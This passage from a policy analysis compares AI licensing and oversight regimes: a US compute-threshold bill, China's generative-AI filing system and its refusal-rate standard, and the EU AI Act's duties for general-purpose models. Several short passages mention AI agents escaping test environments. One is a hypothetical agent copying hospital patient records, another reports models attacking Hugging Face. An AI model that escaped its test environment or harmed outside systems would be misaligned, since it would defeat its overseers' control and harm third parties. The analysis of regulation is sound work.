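Checking Tarn's figures would also be difficult. The bill requires only covered developers to supply information, so if Tarn reports 9.3 × 10^25, the department has no clear power to inspect its records. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes that existing compute rules include no independent technical way to verify what developers report. Outsiders can estimate compute from a model's test scores, but Epoch AI's estimates for models with known figures were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. An error of that size could put the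 estimate for Tarn's first stage anywhere from about 4 × 10^25 to 2 × 10^26.

### Compute as a measure of danger

The main advantage of a compute threshold is that a developer can work out before training whether it will be covered. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) recommends compute for this reason and because it is objective. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) adds that only a few companies can carry out a frontier training run, and only once or twice a year, so a threshold of 10^26 would burden very few. Compute is also related to ability, since Epoch AI was able to estimate one from the other. That evidence covers only models from roughly the same period and excludes those that reason at length before answering.

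The 10^26 figure has no special scientific meaning. Ball and Ramakrishnan found nothing in the research literature to suggest that models become particularly dangerous at that level. Supporters of SB 1047, a 2024 California bill that used the same figure, mostly defended it as a rough marker for the generation of models after GPT-4.

Compute also becomes a less reliable measure of ability over time, because developers find more efficient algorithms. If the compute needed for a given ability halved every year, an ability that took 2 × 10^26 operations in 2025 would take 5 × 10^25 in 2027. A new model with that ability would then fall outside the bill's scope, even though it would be no safer than the 2025 model.

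Distillation, in which a developer trains a small model on a large model's outputs, is a quicker way to the same result. If Tarn used its large model to write 5 trillion tokens of worked answers and trained a 70-billion-parameter model on them, the training would take 2.1 × 10^24 operations. Writing the answers would take about 5 × 10^24 more, at two operations per token for each of the large model's parameters. The total would be only 7% of the threshold, although the small model might have gained much of the large model's ability. The small model would be covered only if the law also counted the large model's training, which the bill does not provide for.

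A developer can also let a model compute for longer when someone uses it, so that it reasons at greater length or tries many answers and chooses the best. According to *Beyond Training* (2026), an ability that would take 10^26 training operations in a model that answers straight away may take only 10^24 in one that compensates with more computing during use. In a 2024 lecture that Ball and Ramakrishnan cite, Noam Brown of OpenAI put the gain from reasoning far higher, at the equivalent of a 100,000-fold improvement in efficiency. There is no settled estimate of how much training a given amount of computing during use can replace, and the figure probably differs greatly between mathematics and, say, writing a novel.

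OpenAI's small o3-mini matched the full-size o1 in mathematics and coding within months, according to Ball and Ramakrishnan. Epoch AI thinks the mini models probably took fewer than 10^25 operations to train, a tenth of the bill's threshold. Hundreds of such models working together might be more dangerous than a single large one, but a rule based on each model's compute would exempt them all.

### How many models a threshold covers

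A fixed threshold also covers more models every year as computing gets cheaper. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected how many models would exceed 10^26 operations, and Epoch AI's separate list of large models gives a count for mid-2025.

| Date | Threshold | Models | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-2025 | 10^25 | 33, plus 22 uncertain cases | List of publicly known models |
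| Mid-2025 | 10^26 | 2 with estimates above it | The same list |
| Start of 2027 | 10^26 | About 30 (range 10 to 80) | Forecast from May 2025 |
| Start of 2030 | 10^26 | 235 (range 61 to 528) | Forecast from May 2025 |

The two models above 10^26 were xAI's Grok-3, at 4.6 × 10^26, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, at 1.5 × 10^26, though Epoch AI calls the Claude figure speculative. Several other leading models had no estimate. The 33 models above 10^25, the level at which the European Union presumes systemic risk, came from 12 developers. The forecasts cover only notable models and count all versions built from one training run as a single model, so a regulator that reviewed each version separately would have far more work.

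A well-staffed office could handle thirty models at the start of 2027 but not two hundred in 2030, most of which would by then be well behind the frontier. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* reports that the compute used for frontier models has doubled about every six months. At that pace, the largest training run of late 2026 would be roughly ten times the size of Grok-3's and about 50 times the bill's threshold.

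The usual remedy is to let the regulator change the computing power threshold. The European Commission can do this without a full vote of the Parliament. The Hawley-Blumenthal bill lets the Energy Secretary propose a new definition, but the definition takes effect only if Congress passes a joint resolution that becomes law. The Secretary's rule therefore amounts to a recommendation, and putting it into effect is in practice about as hard as passing a new act, since most legislation needs 60 votes in the Senate.

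There is a good reason to require a vote of Congress to change the threshold, because a department that could lower it alone could extend its own power to thousands of companies. *RTFB* makes the same complaint about the Center's bill, whose rules were easier to tighten than to relax. But here the vote is required both to raise and to lower the threshold, so the department could not quickly drop harmless old models or add dangerous small ones. Congress could have let the department raise the threshold freely and required a vote only to lower it.

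### Testing ability, or counting money

A law could set its scope by ability directly instead of using compute as a proxy. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) defines frontier AI as general-purpose models and systems no more than a year behind the best on a broad set of tests. This definition would cover a distilled model that performs well, and its threshold would rise as the best models improve. Because it includes systems, a developer could not avoid the law by combining several weaker models.

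The weakness is that a developer learns the score only once the model exists, which is too late for a training licence and possibly too late to prevent theft of the model. The score also depends on how long the model is allowed to reason and how hard the testers try. Because the definition excludes models that are "a year behind", a model that helps with biological weapons would fall outside it once its rivals improved, even though it would be just as dangerous as before. A fixed test for that ability would avoid this problem, and *Frontier AI Auditing* suggests that separate thresholds for specific risks could be used alongside the general one.

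Ball and Ramakrishnan also object that if finding a dangerous ability brings a company under regulation, the company has a reason not to look. This matters a great deal while the public relies on developers to discover such abilities. The only obvious solution is to make testing compulsory for companies chosen by some other criterion.

Their own proposal sets scope by company. In their sample wording, a developer is covered if it spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. Several of the 2026 bills, including the FRONTIER Act, use revenue in a similar way, as WLRN notes in *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). Tarn would not need to count operations or decide when an updated model becomes a new one. The regulator could also examine practices that aren't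 specific to one model, such as how Tarn guards its algorithms, vets new staff and uses its models internally.

They compare this with banking, where a failure in the firm can make a safe product risky overnight. Drug regulators approve each product because a pill does not usually become more dangerous after it leaves the factory. AI models are closer to bank products, because developers keep changing them and a weakness in one can spread to others.

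Companies might split their spending among subsidiaries to stay below $1 billion. Ball and Ramakrishnan answer that banking and labour law already have ways of treating commonly controlled firms as one, and that with so few frontier developers the split would be obvious. This is convincing, but their definition of the spending that counts is less so, because it covers research aimed at abilities "comparable to or surpassing that of typical human cognition", and a company could argue for years about what its researchers were aiming at.

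A spending rule also suits a licence less well than a duty to disclose. If the licence covers the whole company, withdrawing it over one bad model means shutting down everything else the company does, which officials would rarely be willing to do. The law would still have to say which models or decisions need approval.

The methods work better together. Ball and Ramakrishnan mention a hybrid in which a developer that trains one model above 10^26 operations would have its whole business covered by the rules, including its small distilled models. A regulator could use spending or compute to determine which companies are covered, then use tests to determine which of their models need permission. *Beyond Training* similarly treats compute thresholds as a useful first screen that cannot govern what happens after training.

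### A foreign model that anyone can download

All of these methods work poorly for a developer outside the country. Suppose a Chinese company publishes the weights of a model that can break into common business software. The model uses 40 billion parameters for each token and was trained on 30 trillion tokens, so its training took 7.2 × 10^24 operations. The company spent $300 million on AI last year.

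The Hawley-Blumenthal bill would not apply to this model, whose training compute is 7% of the threshold. It also would not have applied to any of the Chinese models on Epoch AI's mid-2025 list, the largest of which was trained with an estimated 3.6 × 10^25 operations. A threshold low enough to cover this model would also cover all 33 models on that list, many of which are now obsolete.

Even if the company had used 2 × 10^26 operations, the bill would be hard to enforce against it. The bill applies to any "person" who builds such a system for American or foreign commerce, so the company would legally have to give the Energy Department its data, and would owe at least $1 million for each day it refused. With no American assets, it could ignore these demands. An American firm that downloaded the model and substantially modified it would be easier to reach, because the bill treats it as a developer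 in its own right. The department could then ask the firm for training data it had never possessed, and the bill has no exception for this.

A spending trigger would not cover the company either, since it spends far less than $1 billion, and American officials could not audit its accounts anyway. Ball and Ramakrishnan acknowledge that their approach would cover too little if dangerous abilities spread to developers behind the frontier, and that they have no very good answer to this. They write that restricting who may possess such models would threaten personal liberty and might achieve little without close cooperation between governments. They would prefer a very large investment in making critical infrastructure harder to attack.

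Capability tests work best here because government testers can download the weights and examine the model without asking anyone. They will learn what it can do only after others have copied it, so the results cannot justify refusing a licence, but the testers can use them to tell software companies which weaknesses to repair first.

The remaining option is to regulate the people who use the model inside the country. The China FIREWALL Act, which Gottheimer and Representative Nick LaLota introduced in October 2026, would bar Chinese open-weight models from government devices and stop agencies from buying software that relies on them, according to MeriTalk. Officials could apply a rule based on a model's origin without measuring its compute or abilities, provided they could tell which products contain the model. The ban might protect agencies from a flawed or sabotaged model, but it would not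 stop a criminal from using the same model against a hospital.

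## China's filing system for generative AI services

In August 2023 China began to require official review of generative AI services for the public. The requirement depends on whether the public can use a service and whether the service could influence opinion, not on training compute or how much a company spends. A small company's homework helper may therefore need the same approval as the country's most capable chatbot.

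The legal basis is the central government's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023). Article 17 requires the provider of a service with "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization" to carry out a security assessment and file its algorithms with the authorities. The Measures don't define that phrase. *Understanding the Role of Algorithm Registers in AI Governance* (Pi, Li and Singh, 2026) explains that in practice officials apply it to all public-facing AI services, including chatbots and image generators.

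### From application to filing number

The regulator is the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which also oversees online content. A company usually starts with an algorithm filing, an online procedure that dates from 2022 rules on recommendation algorithms. *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*, published under the pseudonym Bit Wise, cites sources who described this filing as largely a formality. Generative services for the public then need a second filing, which is much harder.

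The Guangzhou municipal government's guide, *广州市算法备案、大模型备案及登记指引*, sets out the steps of the second filing. The company gets a form from the provincial internet office, assesses its own service and submits a security assessment report, its user agreement, its rules for labelling data, a list of blocked keywords and a set of test questions. It also provides test accounts, some with its extra content filters and some without, so that officials can see what the model produces without them. The provincial office checks the documents and tests the service. If both are satisfactory, it sends the application to the national CAC, which reviews everything again and issues a filing number. If the application fails at the provincial stage, the company corrects its documents or its model and resubmits, but if it fails at the national stage, the company has to file again.

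A product that calls a model someone else has filed needs only a registration with the local office and does not need a security assessment report. Approval can be specific to a type of device. In July 2026, Apple received approval to offer its AI features on iPhones, and in November it registered them for tablets and laptops, according to *Apple Intelligence AI service registers with Chinese regulator* (2026).

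### Registration or licence?

As written, the filing requirement looks like registration, because the 2022 rules that Article 17 of the Measures refers to let a provider file up to ten working days after launch. Article 23 separately obliges providers to obtain administrative permits where other laws require them, which suggests the drafters did not think of filing as a permit.

Bit Wise quotes two leading scholars of Chinese AI policy who reached opposite conclusions about how strict the filing system is. Angela Huyue Zhang reported lawyers saying that many companies now only had to register their assessments with local offices. Matt Sheehan found that regulators ran the process more like a licensing regime, withholding acceptance until they were satisfied with a model's safety. Bit Wise's own interviews with Chinese lawyers in 2024 mostly support Sheehan, as the lawyers described several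 rounds of testing and retraining before the CAC was satisfied.

Officials can withhold a filing number, and a provider that launches without one risks fines and an order to suspend the service, so the filing is in effect a licence. App stores help enforce the requirement. Since November 2026, Apple has required apps in its mainland China store to declare whether they offer generative AI and, if they do, to supply filing details (Sabio, 2026, *Apple Adds AI and Security Assessment Declarations for Apps in China*).

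It is an odd licence, though, because nobody is formally refused one. One lawyer told Bit Wise that a company cannot really fail, since it can always adjust the model and try again. Some companies may repeat this process for a long time. The CAC publishes only successful filings, so outsiders cannot calculate a rejection rate, and a company that is still adjusting its model probably has no decision to challenge.

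### Internal and business use

Article 2 exempts companies and research institutions that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public. A Chinese developer could therefore train its strongest model and give it to all its engineers without filing anything. Some of the American bills have the same gap. The system also does not cover military research or services sold only abroad, as Qian notes in *China's AI Landscape*.

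Services sold to businesses are harder to classify because the Measures never define "the public". *外资企业大模型落地中国* (2026), by the law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal, sets out the arguments for and against applying the Measures to them. A tool that only the staff of one named bank can use is arguably outside the rules, but a standard product that any business can buy may well be inside them, particularly if customers build it into their own apps. Industry insiders told Bit Wise that officials tend to read the scope broadly.

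The rules also apply to foreign developers. Article 20 lets the CAC have a foreign service blocked if it reaches the Chinese public without complying, so foreign companies generally work through a Chinese subsidiary, often using a Chinese model that already has a filing number.

### The figures in the standard

The Measures require providers to take "effective measures" against discrimination and to improve their training data, but both duties are underspecified. The State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), a national standard in force since 1 November 2025, supplies figures. Pi and colleagues call it the de facto benchmark for filing a model. Baidu, Alibaba and DeepSeek helped draft it, alongside universities and state bodies.

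The standard lists 31 risks. Eight concern content that violates "socialist core values", such as terrorism, pornography and incitement to subvert the state. Nine are forms of discrimination, five are commercial violations such as copyright infringement, and seven are violations of other people's rights, including their privacy and health. The last two are inaccurate answers and useless answers in sensitive services such as medicine.

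| What is checked | Minimum sample | Required result |
|---|---|---|
| Each source of training data, before and after collection | Random sample of no fixed size | At most 5% illegal or unhealthy content |
| Training data, by hand | 4,000 items of each type (text, images and so on) | At least 96% acceptable |
| Training data, by software | 10% of the data of each type | At least 98% acceptable |
| The model's answers, by hand | 1,000 questions | At least 90% free of all 31 risks |
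| The model's answers, by software | 1,000 questions | At least 90% free of all 31 risks |
| Questions the model should refuse | 300 questions | Refuses at least 95% |
| Questions the model should answer | 300 questions | Refuses at most 5% |

The company writes the questions itself. Its main question bank must hold at least 2,000, with at least 50 on each of the 17 political and discrimination risks and at least 20 on each of the other risks. It also needs a bank of at least 500 questions the model should refuse and another of at least 500 it should answer, and must update all three banks every month. It must also keep a library of at least 10,000 sensitive keywords and update it every week.

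The bank of questions that a chatbot is expected to answer must include some on China's political system, its history and its ethnic groups. A company therefore cannot pass by building a chatbot that refuses every question about politics.

### A chatbot that refuses too much

Suppose a company called Lanshan has trained a text chatbot on three billion documents. Reviewers read 4,000 of them and reject 120, so 97% are acceptable. Software scans 300 million and flags 4.5 million, leaving 98.5% unflagged. The chatbot then answers 1,000 questions from the main bank, and reviewers find at least one of the 31 risks in 70 of the answers, so it scores 93%. A software check of another 1,000 answers gives 92%. Lanshan has passed all four checks so far.

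The chatbot also refuses 291 (97%) of the 300 questions it should refuse. But its engineers trained it to avoid anything near a sensitive subject, so it refuses 24 (8%) of the 300 harmless questions, including one about the rivers of Xinjiang. The limit is 5%, and a service must achieve every required result to pass, so the chatbot fails.

The engineers make the model less restrictive. It now refuses only 12 harmless questions (4%), but it refuses 282 improper ones (94%), three short of the required 285, so Lanshan fails again. On the third attempt, the chatbot refuses 287 improper questions and 13 harmless ones, which meets the standard.

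### What the figures leave out

Lanshan could run all these checks before applying and see exactly where it fell short, which an applicant under the Center for AI Policy's bill could not have done. An official who knows little about machine learning can also repeat most of the checks. Officials keep some discretion because they can ask their own questions. Bit Wise found no official account of what they test, though every insider interviewed expected content control to be the top priority.

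The 31 risks do not include the ability to help with a cyberattack or a biological weapon. An official could classify a recipe for a nerve agent under terrorism or danger to health, and a conscientious tester probably would. But the 90% pass mark is an average across all the risks. Lanshan's bank of 2,000 questions needs only 20 about danger to people's health. If its chatbot gave dangerous answers to all 20, its score would fall from 93% to about 92%. Testing with the bank of questions the chatbot should refuse might not reveal the problem either, since that bank has to cover only the political and discrimination risks.

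The tests also assess a model's written answers to questions. An AI agent that broke into a company's network in a hundred small steps might never write a sentence that a reviewer would mark as improper. A frontier model could meet every figure in the table and still pose a severe cyber or biological risk, and the regulator would get almost no warning of it from the figures.

Companies seem to have focused on what they are tested on. Global Times' *Chinese police find AI training data problems at over 60% of firms* (2026) describes a December 2026 report by the cybersecurity bureau of the Ministry of Public Security on its inspections of registered models and services. The bureau found that most operators had concentrated on reducing inappropriate answers and lacked verifiable controls over outputs and data. More than 60% of the companies inspected had problems with how they obtained, labelled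 or used training data. At one leading developer, suppliers trained and vetted data labellers without the developer's knowledge, although under the standard providers are meant to organise that training and assess the labellers. The bureau may have picked companies it already suspected, so the 60% figure may not hold for the whole industry. The findings still show that a filing number is weak evidence of how a company behaves after filing.

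Model updates weaken the filing further. Qian examined more than 6,000 records and found that they track model families, so DeepSeek's V3 and its much more capable reasoning model R1 share one entry. Providers must report changes to their filed information within ten working days, and the standard calls for a new in-house assessment after an important update. But the Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026) lists only one service whose filing information changed in September and October, although Chinese developers release new versions far more often than that. CSET, the Georgetown University research centre that translated the standard, doubts that officials can enforce its stricter parts on such a fast-moving industry.

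### Numbers, delays and provinces

The CAC had accepted 64 services by December 2023 and 302 a year later, according to Cui (2025) in *Number of generative AI services developed in China surges*. MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026) gives a total of 748 for the end of 2025. By 31 October 2026 the total was 1,245, and local offices had registered another 955 applications that run on filed models. ABC Color's *China eleva a 1.245 los servicios de IA generativa registrados* (2026) points out that these are not counts of models or companies.

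Qian puts the usual wait at two to five months for a newly developed model and two to three for a product that uses an existing one, though waits vary widely. Hundreds of ordinary products, not only frontier models, have to go through the process. In September and October 2026 the CAC completed 133 filings, more than two a day. A lawyer told Bit Wise in 2024 that the agency was struggling to keep up and was thinking of reserving the full procedure for high-risk models. Pi and colleagues also question whether officials can verify such detailed submissions.

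It is not entirely clear who does the testing. Under the Guangzhou guide, the provincial office does it and the national CAC carries out a technical review. Some of Bit Wise's sources said provincial offices run their own tests, while others said the offices only forward the papers. Practice may differ between provinces. Some lawyers also believed the CAC had passed the testing to outside agencies, which they could not name.

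Five provinces and cities account for over 80% of the models and products in Qian's data. Beijing had more than 200 filed models in January 2026, or 30% of the national total, according to the Beijing municipal government's *Beijing Ranks First Nationwide in Both AI Model Registration Quantity* (2026). Companies and engineers are concentrated in the same places, so these figures don't prove that some offices are more lenient.

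Local subsidies are a stronger reason to suspect provincial offices of favouritism. Shanghai's Xuhui District raised its reward for filing a model from 2 million to 5 million yuan (about $715,000) between 2023 and 2025, and dozens of cities offer similar rewards. Many local governments also cite the number of filed models as a sign that they are innovative. A provincial office that rejects a model may therefore lose its region money and prestige. The national review should limit any favouritism, but outsiders cannot check this without figures on rejections by province.

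### Critics and defenders

Human Rights in China's *HRIC Digital Rights Report July 2026* (2026) objects to the purpose of the system. It argues that political requirements are increasingly part of the design and operation of AI systems themselves, extending censorship beyond media and online platforms. The standard supports this argument, since its list of risks begins with incitement to overthrow the socialist system and includes harm to the "national image". The public cannot easily scrutinise the results, because the CAC releases only brief summaries in downloadable documents and does not publish the technical submissions.

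Defenders of the system stress its gradual approach. In People's Daily Online's *Legal tools essential for AI regulation*, a state media article, the Beijing judge Yan Jun says that attempting perfect rules early in a technology's life is unrealistic and potentially stifling. Mondaq's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Governance Calls For Effective Legislation* similarly argues for narrow rules first and a national law later, and recommends eventually giving the filing and assessment rules a firmer basis in higher-level law.

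China had a working review process within weeks of issuing its rules. Officials who can examine models before launch could one day test them for dangerous abilities too, but the same power lets them decide which political answers hundreds of millions of people receive. A democratic government could use China's sampling methods and pass marks with a different list of risks.

### From content to the whole life of a system

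*中国人工智能监管法规全景解析* (解, 任 and 周, 2026), a survey from the law firm Han Kun, covers several rules that China has since added around the filing. Since September 2025, providers have had to label AI-generated content both visibly and in the file's metadata. Ethics rules from March 2026 apply to companies and universities that do AI research, even if they never offer a service to the public. These rules require outside experts to review some projects, such as highly autonomous systems for safety-sensitive uses. Since July 2026, providers of AI companions have needed a security assessment at launch and again when the service reaches one million registered users or 100,000 monthly active users.

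Loss of control first appeared in China's rules on AI agents. A May 2026 policy lists it as a risk and tells developers to improve their ability to detect, block and recover from improper behaviour, Outlook India's *AI 'Breaking Loose'* reports. Officials are also drafting a mandatory safety standard for agents. In September, Wang Lihong, a senior CAC official, urged particular vigilance over frontier models that escape test environments and attack real systems.

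On 3 November 2026 Wang Ruomeng of the National Development and Reform Commission, the economic planning agency, announced safety standards covering AI systems from development to operation. According to Báo Mới's *Trung Quốc dự định ban hành bộ tiêu chuẩn*, the agency will speed up legislation on data, computing power and algorithms, and developers will have to disclose safety risks, incidents and vulnerabilities. Companies will get transition periods and supervised trials to test products and correct mistakes.

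Rules this broad could cover training and internal use, which the 2023 Measures do not. The announcement does not specify what a developer would have to prove at those stages or whether an official could stop a training run. Tests will also be harder to write than they were for content, because a reviewer can count improper answers in an afternoon but has no comparable way to measure how likely a model is to break out of its test environment.

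## The European Union's rules for general-purpose models

The European Union's AI Act requires developers to notify the European Commission, the Union's executive, of their most capable models. Developers do not need the Commission's approval to train, use or release these models, so the scheme is not a licence. However, under the Act's text, as reproduced by the Emerging Technology Observatory, the Commission may ask a developer to restrict a model's availability, withdraw it or recall it. A developer that fails to comply risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

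A developer can release a model in Europe unless the Commission acts, whereas a Chinese chatbot has to wait for its filing number. The burden is therefore on the Commission, but the Act is vague about how much it has to show. Before the Commission can ask a developer to reduce a risk, it must have evaluated the model and found "serious and substantiated concern". The Act does not require this for withdrawal, which need only be "necessary and appropriate", even though withdrawal is the harsher measure. A court would probably expect at least as much evidence for withdrawal as for a request to reduce a risk.

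### Models with systemic risk

Some duties apply to nearly all general-purpose models, such as publishing a summary of the training data. The Act imposes stricter duties on models with "systemic risk", which roughly means a risk of large-scale harm across the Union. It presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. Tarn AI's first training stage, which fell just short of the Hawley-Blumenthal threshold, used more than nine times that amount.

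Tarn must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will. It can work out the compute from its training plan, so the deadline may fall before training has begun. The Commission's *General FAQ* likewise tells companies to notify when they are developing such a model. Tarn may argue that its model is an exception that poses no systemic risk, but it has to prove this.

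The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. This lets it cover a small model distilled from a large one, which a rule based only on compute would not cover. It can change the threshold too, unless the European Parliament or the Council, which represents the member states' governments, objects within a few months.

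### Four duties in general words

Article 55 of the Act gives the developer of a model with systemic risk four duties:

- evaluate the model using "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art", including deliberate attempts to make it misbehave
- assess and mitigate systemic risks that may come from developing, releasing or using it
- keep track of serious incidents and report them to the Commission's AI Office "without undue delay"
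- ensure "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the model and the physical infrastructure it depends on

Tarn's safety team could not work from this list alone. The first duty depends on standardised protocols, but the Act does not name one for testing whether a model helps with biological weapons. The second does not specify how low a risk must be before Tarn may release the model. Security that is "adequate" against ordinary criminals might fail against a foreign intelligence service, and the Act does not specify which of them Tarn should prepare for.

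The Act, as adopted in 2024, has another drafting gap. One clause lets the Commission ask a developer to comply with Articles 53 and 54, which deal with documents and legal representatives, but omits Article 55. The Commission can still fine a company for breaching Article 55, or demand specific precautions after evaluating the model.

### What the Code of Practice added

Legislators expected the general wording to need more detail. A developer can show that it complies by following a code of practice or, once one exists, a harmonised standard (a technical specification from Europe's official standards bodies). A developer that follows neither must convince the Commission that its own methods are adequate.

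According to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025), 13 independent experts wrote the code, with input from more than 1,000 organisations and individuals, including model developers. The code's safety chapter, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025), in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, calls for each company to write a "framework" setting out how it will decide whether a model's risks are acceptable. The company divides each risk into tiers, describes the precautions it would need at each tier and estimates when its models will reach the next one. It must confirm the framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission, and at least two weeks before release. The AI Office then gets an unredacted copy within five business days.

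The company runs lighter tests throughout the model's life, at trigger points it chooses, such as a certain amount of training or a wider group of users. Before release it must carry out a full assessment, in which it identifies the risks, analyses them and decides whether they are acceptable. If they aren't, it adds precautions and starts again. It reports the results to the AI Office in a Safety and Security Model Report, according to LexBlog. It must also review the framework at least once a year, or sooner if, for example, a serious incident or near miss suggests that a model's risks are unacceptable.

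Tarn would now know which documents to prepare and when to send them. The AI Office would receive much of the evidence a licensing body would want, some of it before release, but Tarn could release its model without waiting for an answer.

### One duty, from the Act to the report

Article 55 requires companies to report "relevant information" about incidents without undue delay, and the code adds specific deadlines. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025), the first report is due within 2 to 15 days, depending on severity. The company must then send updates every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that.

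Suppose one of Tarn's agents gets out of a test and copies patient records from a hospital's supplier, and Tarn's staff discover this on 4 March. The first report is due between 6 and 19 March, depending on how serious the incident is. Tarn sends it on 9 March, with a timeline, the harm done, the people affected, the model's role in the incident, the corrective measures and a root cause analysis. It sends updates on 6 April and 4 May. If it resolves the incident on 12 May, the final report is due by 11 July.

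An official could check these dates without knowing anything about machine learning. A report's content is harder to check, and a company that wants more time has a reason to put an incident in a less serious category. Samwald and colleagues remove one excuse for delay, because the code does not treat a report as an admission of wrongdoing. They also want companies to set up record-keeping in advance, since the records that explain an incident may be overwritten before anyone notices it.

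The duty already applied when OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face in July 2026. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026) reports that Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's work on the Act, complained that the EU had learned of the attack from a company blog post. Euractiv's *EXCLUSIF : L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* links to an earlier story that OpenAI had notified the EU under the Act. Both accounts could be true if the notification came after the blog post. The Commission could not yet fine anyone for a late report because its enforcement powers began in August 2026.

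### Dates and signatories

| Date | What happened or is due |
|---|---|
| 2 May 2025 | Deadline for the code |
| 10 July 2025 | The Commission receives and publishes the final code |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties begin for new models |
| 2 August 2026 | The Commission can investigate, order changes and fine |
| 24 August 2026 | First formal requests for information |
| 2 August 2027 | Models released before August 2025 must comply |

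The code was ten weeks late, which left companies just over three weeks to read it before their duties began. For a year after that, the Commission could not punish them. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Andreas Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model developers, recalls the AI Office's approach in that period as very cooperative.

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed the code, according to Soares (2026), in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*. X signed only the safety chapter, and Meta did not sign. Meta still has all its duties under the Act, but it must show another way of meeting them. This probably also makes more work for the AI Office, because officials have to assess Meta's methods from scratch instead of comparing them with the code.

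Signing the code gives a company less legal protection than complying with a harmonised standard would. Complying with a standard would create a presumption that the company had met the duties the standard covers, so the Commission would have to show otherwise. Signatories get no such presumption, and the code states that following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance. However, the Commission must take a signatory's commitments into account when it sets a fine.

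### Principles or rules

The Act's four duties are principles, and the 15-day deadline is a rule. Any licensing law has to decide how much of each to use. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) uses the requirement that frontier AI systems be safe and secure as an example of a principle. A rule might require developers to test for dangerous capabilities under a named protocol. Rules give developers more certainty and are easier to enforce, but they go out of date quickly and encourage box-ticking. Principles adapt better, but they create more uncertainty and are more expensive to enforce.

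Schuett and colleagues recommend starting mostly with principles, while regulators and outside parties closely watch how companies apply them and governments urgently build their own expertise. The requirements should then probably become more specific over time. They assume that the risks are poorly understood and change fast, that many safety practices are still immature, and that developers are best placed to improve them. They also assume that regulators know too little to write detailed rules but can judge whether a company's practices are adequate, and that developers can cope with some uncertainty. They accept that anyone who disputes these assumptions might reasonably want more rules from the beginning.

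China's experience supports the warning about box-ticking, since most companies there concentrated on the improper answers that the national standard counts. An early European rule with a pass mark for dangerous capabilities might have had the same effect. But the argument is weaker for duties that do not depend on unsettled science. Setting a deadline for incident reports did not require better research, and Schuett and colleagues agree that some requirements can be rules from the start.

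The main objection is that developers help write their own obligations. Schuett and colleagues themselves assume that developers' incentives do not match the public interest. Yet the Act allows the AI Office to invite developers to help draw up the code, and they took part. The European Commission's *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (March 2025) had 16 commitments for models with systemic risk, and the final version has ten. The Act also suggested performance indicators where appropriate, but the third draft contained none and said not to expect them in the final code.

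This is not proof that companies weakened the code. Drafters can merge commitments without losing their content, the third draft sharpened the reporting commitments in place of the indicators, and independent experts were in charge of the text. (Markus Anderljung, who co-wrote *From Principles to Rules*, was a vice-chair of one of the working groups.)

A bigger problem is that the final code lets each company choose its own limit for acceptable risk, as long as it justifies the choice. Tarn might decide to release a model only if it raises a novice's chance of completing a dangerous laboratory procedure by less than 10 percentage points, while a competitor might allow 30. The code does require a "state-of-the-art" framework, so the AI Office could point to Tarn's limit and ask why its competitor cannot meet it. That works only while at least one company is careful, because the state of the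 art would be lax if the whole industry were.

Letting companies propose limits is defensible for a few years, provided someone competent can reject bad ones. The European approach therefore depends heavily on the AI Office's ability to do so.

### Thirty-six evaluators

The AI Office's evaluation unit had 36 staff just before the enforcement powers began, as Stan (2026) reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. A year earlier, Epoch AI had counted 33 models trained with more than 10^25 operations, or about one for each member of staff, and there are certainly more now. If a thorough evaluation took four people three months, the unit could complete 36 a year only if it did no other work.

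The unit's subject matter is also very broad. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reports that developers must address risks ranging from biological and nuclear incidents to hacking, manipulation, violations of fundamental rights and models escaping human control. Few people could judge both a company's virology tests and its defences against hackers.

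The AI Office has outside help from a scientific panel of 60 independent experts and a lead scientific adviser, Alessandro Abate of Oxford, according to Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules*. Under the Act, the Commission can appoint independent experts to evaluate a model and can demand access to the model and its source code. Etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026) reports that the Commission is also building its own secure test environments so that it does not have to rely only on what developers report.

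The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), a package of amendments known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, extends the AI Office's supervision to more of the products that companies build on their own models, and to AI in the largest online platforms and search engines. According to the preamble, the Commission should give the AI Office adequate staff and money, including enough permanent technical experts, but the preamble sets no headcount or sum and leaves the matter to the ordinary budget process. The Act does not require the Commission to report until August 2028 on whether the AI Office needs more resources.

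Understaffing is a particular problem for a system based on principles. If the AI Office lacks the time to read Tarn's framework, Tarn's limit of 10 percentage points stands, and so does its competitor's limit of 30. If a licensing body were equally understaffed, each unread application would instead hold up a release. Companies would then have a reason to press for more staff, but they have no such reason under the European system.

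### Late standards

The Act has a separate set of rules for high-risk AI systems, such as those that police or border officials use, and AI safety components in products like medical devices. Companies were supposed to learn from harmonised standards what these rules meant in practice. The standards were late, and so were the fallback specifications, the guidance and many of the national authorities. By March 2026, seven months after the deadline, only eight member states had told the Commission which body would be their point of contact, according to 高.

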